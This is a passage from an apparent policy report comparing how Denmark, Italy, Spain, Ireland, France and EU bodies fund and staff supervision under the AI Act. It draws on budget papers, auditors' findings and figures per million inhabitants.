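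The data protection authority got a tenth of the total and nothing for salaries, although it had to supervise two of the bans. The Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Sigurd Agersnap* (2025) justified the split by saying that the ministry expected more cases at the agency, which also had to coordinate the other authorities. Those are reasonable grounds, but a month earlier the ministry had told parliament that it had no estimate of the number of cases. The finance document describes the authority's work on the AI Act as a "low" level of implementation.

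The DKK 18 million for the agency was partly offset by a cut of DKK 2 million in its funds that year to help make public data free of charge (Folketinget, 2025). The government had separately set aside DKK 17 million for a regulatory sandbox from 2024 to 2027, according to the Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Aktstk. 158* (2024). This averages DKK 4.25 million a year, divided between advice on privacy law and, later, advice on the AI Act. The money to enforce the bans, by contrast, came from a reserve for a single year. The agency was still carrying out inspections in 2026, so it must have found money for that year as well.

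### Italy's clause and Spain's agency

Italy was the first member state to pass a comprehensive national law to go with the AI Act. Law 132/2025 took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 20 makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority, while the central bank and the securities and insurance regulators supervise their own sectors.

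The law also contains a financial neutrality clause, Article 27, which says that it must not add to public spending and that the authorities must carry it out with their existing staff, equipment and money. The only exception is €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI trials in the foreign ministry's services, so there is no new money for inspectors. Another article allows up to €1 billion of public venture capital for companies in AI, cybersecurity and related technologies, which is compatible with the clause because the money comes from an existing fund.

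Italy's supervisors may still have enough resources despite the neutrality clause, because the cybersecurity agency already employs technical specialists and a later budget law can give it more. The Danish bill was also presented as costing nothing, and DKK 20 million followed. But the Italian clause is stricter than the Danish statement, because it requires the agencies to manage without new money. This is in tension with Article 70 of the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources. If an annual review finds that the agencies lack experts, the government will have to move staff from other work or pass new legislation to pay for more experts.

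Spain did things in the opposite order. The government established AESIA in 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. Parliament had authorised it in the state budget for 2022, with an initial €5 million. At the pay and overheads assumed in the earlier example of a supervisor, this would support a staff of about 40 for a year:

€5,000,000 ÷ (2 × €62,400) ≈ 40

That is an indication of scale rather than a count of AESIA's posts, because a new agency also has to furnish offices and buy equipment. The sum also dates from before anyone knew what the final Act would require of the agency.

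Spain set up its AI agency, AESIA, before giving it full legal powers. According to CMS, the Spanish bill would have AESIA supervise most of the bans, the transparency rules, and high-risk systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services such as credit. Other authorities would cover the police, migration and the courts. As of June 2026, the bill was still a draft and Spain had yet to confirm its notifying authority. Italy had passed its law by then, but without new money for its supervisors.

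### Sums per million inhabitants

Dividing by population makes the sums easier to compare, although they were meant for different things.

| Country | Posts | Sum | Source and duration | Per million inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Pay for about 12, no increase | €2.7 million, including the Data Act | Government reserve, 2025 only | €450,000 |
| Spain | Enough for about 40 | €5 million | State budget, initial sum for 2022 | €105,000 |
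| Italy | No new posts | No new money for supervision | Existing budgets, no end date | €0 |

Denmark appears to spend four times as much per inhabitant as Spain. Much of the difference comes from Denmark's smaller population. A system for receiving complaints costs about the same to build for six million people as for 48 million, so small countries pay more per head for the same service. The Danish agency's staff pay alone comes to about €127,000 per million inhabitants, close to the Spanish figure. Some of that pay was for work on the Data Act, and excluding it would lower the Danish figure further.

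None of the three sums is a secure yearly budget for AI supervision. The Danish grant expired after eight months, the Spanish sum was start-up money, and the Italian clause guarantees no money. A supervisor that hires a machine-learning engineer permanently needs to know it can still pay the salary years later, especially if a technology company is offering the engineer more.

### What existing authorities can save

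Ireland has spread supervision more widely than most countries. In 2025, its government designated 15 existing bodies to supervise AI, each in its own field (Technology's Legal Edge, *Ready, Set, Regulate*, 2025). A new National AI Office, due by August 2026, was to coordinate them and provide some central services. Finland's law, in force since January 2026, also relies on existing authorities, with the transport and communications agency as the contact point.

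There are good arguments for using existing authorities. CMS doubts that one regulator could do the job, because AI is becoming part of every regulated activity. A central bank that supervises lending cannot ignore the software used to decide who gets a loan, and it already knows how banks assess borrowers. Existing authorities also have offices, legal departments and inspectors who visit companies for other reasons, so they can spread some of these costs over their other work. The Danish ministry also read the Act as encouraging states to use their existing structures.

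What existing authorities mostly lack is people who can test an AI system, and sharing supervision multiplies the number of places that need them. Suppose that each Irish body hires just one AI specialist at the study's €62,400, with the same amount again for overheads:

15 × 2 × €62,400 = €1,872,000 a year

That is roughly €350,000 per million inhabitants for Ireland, which has about 5.4 million. If ten Dutch authorities each hired one specialist, it would cost €1,248,000 a year, or about €70,000 per million. But one specialist working alone can't carry out an audit like that of the recruitment program described earlier. Ireland could instead spend the same amount on a central team of 15 that helps whichever authority has a difficult case. The National AI Office could provide this team, but only if it has testers as well as coordinators.

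CMS itself provides some evidence for the sceptics. The Act lets an authority demand a high-risk system's source code under certain conditions, but the firm expects most authorities to find the code too difficult to interpret. CMS advises companies that would rather keep their code to themselves, so it has reason to play down the usefulness of this power. Still, its prediction is hard to dispute for a small inspectorate whose experience is with toys or recycling.

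Shared supervision also creates problems that don't appear in budgets. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, warned in its *Høringssvar om forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) that having several market surveillance authorities can create confusion, and called for a clear, unified structure. A town that uses one program to match jobseekers with courses may have to deal with a privacy regulator and an AI regulator that disagree. CMS expects conflicting interpretations across the EU, at least in the first years, even with the AI Board and a procedure that lets the Commission review national measures. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (2026), the legal scholar Schrepel similarly sees enforcement as the main test for the single market, now that more than half of the national AI laws and bills since 2021 apply the EU's Act.

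A single main authority avoids only some of this. Germany plans to give the central role to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which already supervises telecoms and energy. But existing bodies would remain responsible for products such as machinery, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that a market surveillance authority must be fully independent in sensitive fields such as policing and migration. Poland's bill creates a new commission, which is probably the more expensive way to start because it will have to recruit staff and build its own administration. However, a new body needs its own budget, so parliament can see what AI supervision costs and notice if the government cuts the funding.

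Using existing authorities therefore saves money on offices, inspectors and sector knowledge, but not on technical staff. A government that spends the savings on a shared team of testers may get better supervision for less than the price of a new agency. If it gives an authority AI Act duties without more money for staff, the authority has to cut back on other work. Denmark's data protection authority was in roughly that position in 2025.

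## What auditors and supervisory authorities report

Denmark's budget papers show what a ministry asked parliament for, but not whether the money was enough or what it achieved. Auditors can find out more because they can demand files and accounts, and supervisory authorities know from their own work what resources they lack. However, most auditors who have looked at AI examined spending on research, computing and adoption, and their reports contain only scattered findings on ethics and supervision.

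### The EU audit of 2024

The European Court of Auditors published Special Report 08/2024, on the EU's ambitions for AI, on 29 May 2024. The report examined how the Commission had coordinated the AI plans of 2018 and 2021 and managed EU money for AI. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), the audit period ran from 2018 to 2022 for research support and to 2023 for regulatory initiatives. The AI Act was outside the scope. Nordot reported that the auditors also surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy. Because the audit was of the Commission, it does not show whether national ethics committees met.

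Ten member states met the June 2019 deadline for a national strategy, five published one later, and four still had none at the end of 2023, according to the Portuguese news site Notícias ao Minuto. These figures leave eight states unaccounted for. The five probably include only states that published in the months just after the deadline, since Van Roy had counted 15 strategies by February 2020. The Joint Research Centre had counted 23 by February 2022, so the total seems not to have changed for almost two years after that. Belgium's federal government published a plan in 2022, but the auditors may not have counted it as a strategy.

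Missing information about money was a bigger problem than late strategies. The European Court of Auditors found it unclear how much each state would contribute to the EU's target of €20 billion a year, so nobody had an overview for the EU as a whole. The Commission lacked the tools and information to coordinate the states, and had no proper system for monitoring how AI investments performed. If the Commission could not tell how much a government was spending on AI in total, it was unlikely to know how much went to an ethics council.

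The auditors also found that the EU itself had spent €600 million less on AI than planned because its research programme, Horizon Europe, started late in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). In its official replies, the European Commission said it had mobilised more than €3 billion in calls for proposals in 2021 and 2022, well above its plan of €1 billion a year. Both statements may be true, because a call for proposals only offers money, which researchers receive later.

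### Four recommendations accepted, four refused

The auditors made five recommendations, two of them in several parts. The European Commission replied to eight points and accepted half of them.

| Recommendation | Target date | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's investment targets | Mid-2025 | Accepted |
| Agree on national investment targets | End of 2024 | Refused |
| Monitor the EU's AI plan regularly | From 2025 | Accepted |
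| Evaluate the need for a special funding scheme for small AI companies | Mid-2025 | Refused |
| Give small companies a single access point to EU-funded AI facilities | Mid-2026 | Accepted |
| Tag AI spending across the whole EU budget | End of 2025 | Refused |
| Set performance targets specific to AI | End of 2025 | Refused |
| Do more to get research results used | End of 2025 | Accepted |

The Commission argued that national targets would fragment European investment. Governments might all fund research in popular areas such as generative AI and spend too little on important but less popular ones. The Commission preferred EU targets and shared facilities such as supercomputers.

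This is a good argument for supercomputers, which several countries can share. It is much weaker for supervision, because the AI Act requires every state to have its own authorities, whatever the others spend. Supervision is also probably one of the less popular areas that the Commission was worried about, but the auditors had not proposed a separate target for it, so the Commission had no reason to discuss one.

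The Commission objected on practical grounds to tagging AI spending across the 2021–2027 budget. The EU institutions had agreed to track spending across that budget only for climate, biodiversity and gender equality. Adding AI would require data that many programmes' rules don't oblige anyone to supply, and would mean more paperwork for recipients and national governments. The Commission was already tagging AI spending within Horizon Europe.

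The national governments mostly sided with the Commission. In November 2024, the Council of the European Union agreed that the 2018 targets could no longer serve as a benchmark and called for a revised Coordinated Plan. But it warned that prescriptive national targets could distort investment, and wanted more effort to commercialise research results rather than more monitoring work for recipients. It was closer to the auditors on performance targets, and invited the Commission to assess whether it needed AI-specific indicators.

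The ministers who approved these conclusions had an interest in the outcome, because national targets would have bound their own governments. That interest helps to explain why the most demanding recommendation got so little support, though their argument about duplication may still be right.

### What the Commission has done since

The OECD monitored the Coordinated Plan for the Commission and presented its report in June 2025 to a group of member states' representatives under the AI Board. It had surveyed and interviewed policymakers in 2024 and found that fewer than half of the member states had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. Few had commissioned an external evaluation or reported regularly to the public.

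The OECD recommends common EU indicators, which the Commission and the states had already committed to agreeing on during 2019. It also observes that the lack of AI tags in EU programmes makes budgets harder to monitor and countries harder to compare. The Commission had accepted the recommendation to monitor AI investment but refused to introduce these tags.

There is less sign of a new investment target. The OECD's 2025 report still describes the aim as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. But in February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, and an action plan followed in April. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, thinks the EU auditors' criticism contributed to this change of direction. It adds in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the results will depend on the EU's next long-term budget.

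### France's missing budget line for ethics

The same French report is the most detailed audit of a national AI strategy in this field. From March to May 2025, the auditors inspected documents at about 20 public bodies and interviewed about 50 people. The bodies could comment on the draft, but the Cour decided what to publish, whereas the Joint Research Centre's reviewers had asked governments to validate their text.

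When the French president announced the strategy in March 2018, an ethical framework for AI was one of its four priorities. The state planned to spend €1,527 million on the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, but committed about €1,272 million. The Cour des comptes divides this money among research, defence and security, public administration and data, the economy, and higher education, with no separate heading for ethics. Research received €143 million more than planned, the economy received €276 million less, and higher education received nothing.

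The auditors conclude that the first phase concentrated on research and left aside most of what the government had announced under the other priorities. In 2025, about a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations had still largely not been carried out.

Some work on ethics and trust fell under other headings. The defence ministry set up an ethics committee in January 2020, which has since given opinions on autonomy in lethal weapons and on the armed forces' use of AI. A pilot project called RegalIA brought in researchers to help a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The state also funded a "grand challenge" on how to secure and certify AI systems. The challenge produced more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI, at various stages of maturity, and helped bring companies into the committees that write AI standards.

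Such work can fade without anyone cancelling it. The grand challenge, for example, lost momentum when its coordinators left, and the records of its funding and results have gaps. The French auditors found a similar weakness in the strategy as a whole, where officials had gradually stopped tracking indicators.

In another programme, the "Challenges IA", companies and public bodies set problems for AI developers to solve. An evaluation by the economy ministry found that the sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested how robust it was for the intended use. Methods for assessing AI would have helped the strategy's industrial aims as well as the people whom a faulty system might harm.

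The figures for the first phase are approximate because the responsible departments had not kept a full record of what the state planned, committed and spent, and had great difficulty reconstructing one for the auditors. The lack of a heading for ethics is therefore poor evidence that France spent nothing on it, but if officials could not say what they had spent on AI research, they are unlikely to have had a reliable figure for ethics.

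### An institute with €36 million on paper

The records are better for the second phase, which the government announced in November 2021 with €1.5 billion of state money. It later cut the budget to €1,055 million. The Cour des comptes tracked this funding up to 30 June 2025.

| Second phase, € million | Planned | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phase | 1,055.2 | 830 | 289 |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 |
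| of which the evaluation institute | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| of which test facilities for four sectors | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

With six months left, the French state had paid out 27% of the planned budget. The evaluation institute, Inesia, had received none of its €36 million, and the government had not yet chosen an agency to manage the money. Inesia's task is to assess AI models and their security, so it is the part of the French strategy closest to the "methods for assessing a system" that Foffano and colleagues had in mind.

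The zero has innocent explanations. The government had announced Inesia only in January 2025, and the institute is a partnership of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. Their staff can begin work without the new money, which may take a while to arrive. Under the French investment plan, any decision above €15 million needs the prime minister's approval, which takes several months. The strategy's largest programme, for university research centres, received its first commitment of money three years after it was announced.

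The heading "embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI" also makes the sum for trust look bigger than it is. About €159 million of the €221 million was for chips and for AI that runs inside devices such as vehicles:

65.6 + 50.0 + 24.9 + 18.4 = 158.9

One of these four items, a software platform, also covers trustworthy AI, so the division isn't perfectly clean. The clearest items for trust are Inesia and the facilities where companies can test AI for health, farming, cities and factories and check whether it complies with the law. Together they make up 4.1% of the planned budget:

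(36.0 + 7.4) ÷ 1,055.2 = 0.041

That is a higher share than the 1.3% Spain planned for ethics and regulation in 2021, though the two shares cover different things. The French share falls to 2% when measured by payments, or €5.8 million of €289 million. The strategy also funded research on trustworthy AI as part of a €73 million research programme, but the programme's figures don't list that research separately.

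In 2024, the French government chose four indicators to measure the success of the second phase of its AI strategy. For both generative AI and embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, the indicator was the total capital raised by French AI start-ups, which does not measure whether AI systems become safer or fairer.

The Cour des comptes is fairly favourable and calls the progress on trust real. It notes that France won a part in every EU-funded programme of AI test facilities and leads a project to prepare for the EU's testing structures under the AI Act. These achievements are verifiable, but they are better evidence that French institutions can win such projects than that they have tested many systems.

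The auditors are more critical of how the government learned from earlier phases. It launched the second phase without evaluating the first, and the third, in February 2025, without thoroughly evaluating either. Trustworthy AI is one of the third phase's four priorities, but the sums the auditors mention when describing that phase are for breakthrough projects, cloud services, computing, university chairs and chips.

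They recommend a thorough evaluation and a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, which would replace a national coordinator whose team is essentially one deputy. They also want regulators, certifiers and test centres to have their own group within the national council on AI. This would give the people who assess AI a regular say in the strategy at very little cost.

### Twelve audit offices compare notes

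France also took part in a joint project of 12 national audit offices between May 2024 and December 2025. The offices agreed on nine topics and more than 92 questions, from budgets to information security, and each gathered answers in its own country. Eight of the offices are from EU member states (Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia), and the others are from Albania, Israel, North Macedonia and Switzerland. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the European association of audit offices, gives most results as percentages, which the table converts into numbers of countries.

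| Measure | Countries reporting it |
|---|---|
| Clearly defined AI budget | 5 of 11 |
| Published guidelines on AI in government | 5 of 10 |
| Rules or guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy | 6 of 8 |
| Compulsory bias audit before a public AI system goes into use | 2 of 9 |

Every country that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, but half had not published any guidelines. The auditors conclude that governments have assigned responsibility faster than they have explained what officials should do, and that ethical principles often come without tests. The last two rows of the table support these conclusions, and making developers measure discrimination is much harder than telling them to avoid it.

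The five countries that broke down their AI spending divided it differently, but infrastructure and computing often received the largest shares. One country put 49% into high-performance computing. Regulation and governance were typically among the smaller items when governments listed them. The French and Spanish budgets follow the same pattern.

The numbers are small, and four of the 12 countries are outside the EU. The results on bias audits don't name the countries, so the two with compulsory audits may both be outside the EU. The answers also vary in quality, since some offices carried out full audits while others could not get a reply to every question. The results are therefore weaker evidence than the French audit, where the auditors traced individual payments, but stronger than a ministry's description of its own work.

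Staff appear to be scarcer than money. Eleven of the 12 countries named a shortage of skilled people as a barrier to AI in the public sector, and eight named financial constraints. All 12 reported a shortage of AI experts. These answers are mainly about using AI, but supervisory authorities have to recruit from the same small group of people. Only six countries answered EUROSAI's question about the AI Act's challenges and opportunities, and one of them said that specialists with the necessary knowledge expect more than a civil service salary.

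### What supervisors lack, and who says so

Data protection authorities have the longest experience of enforcing an EU digital law with limited staff, and several will also supervise AI. In interviews that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published in 2024, staff at these authorities across the EU said they lacked people and money, and that the number of complaints left them little time for their own investigations.

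Heads of supervisory authorities know the work best, but they also have an interest in saying they need more staff. Interviews with them can show where workload is a problem, such as complaints leaving too little time for inspections, but they are a poor guide to how many more people an authority needs.

France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, found that getting national health data for research, including to train AI, can take more than six months. Applicants need case-by-case permission from the data protection authority, Cnil, and from a scientific and ethics committee. The health insurance fund then has to supply the data, a task it took on without new resources while the planned national platform was running at a reduced pace.

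Even here, money is only part of the explanation. More staff at the insurance fund would presumably shorten the wait, but so might a simpler procedure that didn't require two approvals for every project. The French auditors also describe Cnil as very active on AI. It has published practical guidance since 2023, which companies and the public use widely, and has given tailored help to promising projects. Such guidance can prevent violations, but Cnil needs another way to identify companies that ignore it.

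In its replies to the auditors, the European Commission promised to give the new AI Office "the necessary resources and technical competence". The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 and about 40 in September. Eight think tanks want the unit to have 160 by 2030, four times the September figure, which would require adding almost 30 people a year.

Anyone with access to the staff list can check the count of 36, but the 160 is a judgement about how much work there will be. The think tanks would not receive the salaries, so their interest is less direct than an authority's, but they presumably already wanted stricter enforcement when they signed the letter. An outsider would need to know how many models the unit has to evaluate and how long each evaluation takes to test their figure.

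National governments are likely to understate what their AI authorities need, while the authorities themselves are likely to overstate it. Article 70 requires governments to assess these authorities' resources in a report every two years, and a government that reports a shortage is admitting that it has not met its obligations. Case files would help show what the authorities need, since they record how many complaints arrived, how long the authority took to handle each one and whether anyone tested the system.

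The EU's auditors could collect such records, at least from the AI Office. In its 2024 conclusions, the Council of the European Union invited the auditors to follow up on their report and take the AI Act and the AI Office into account.
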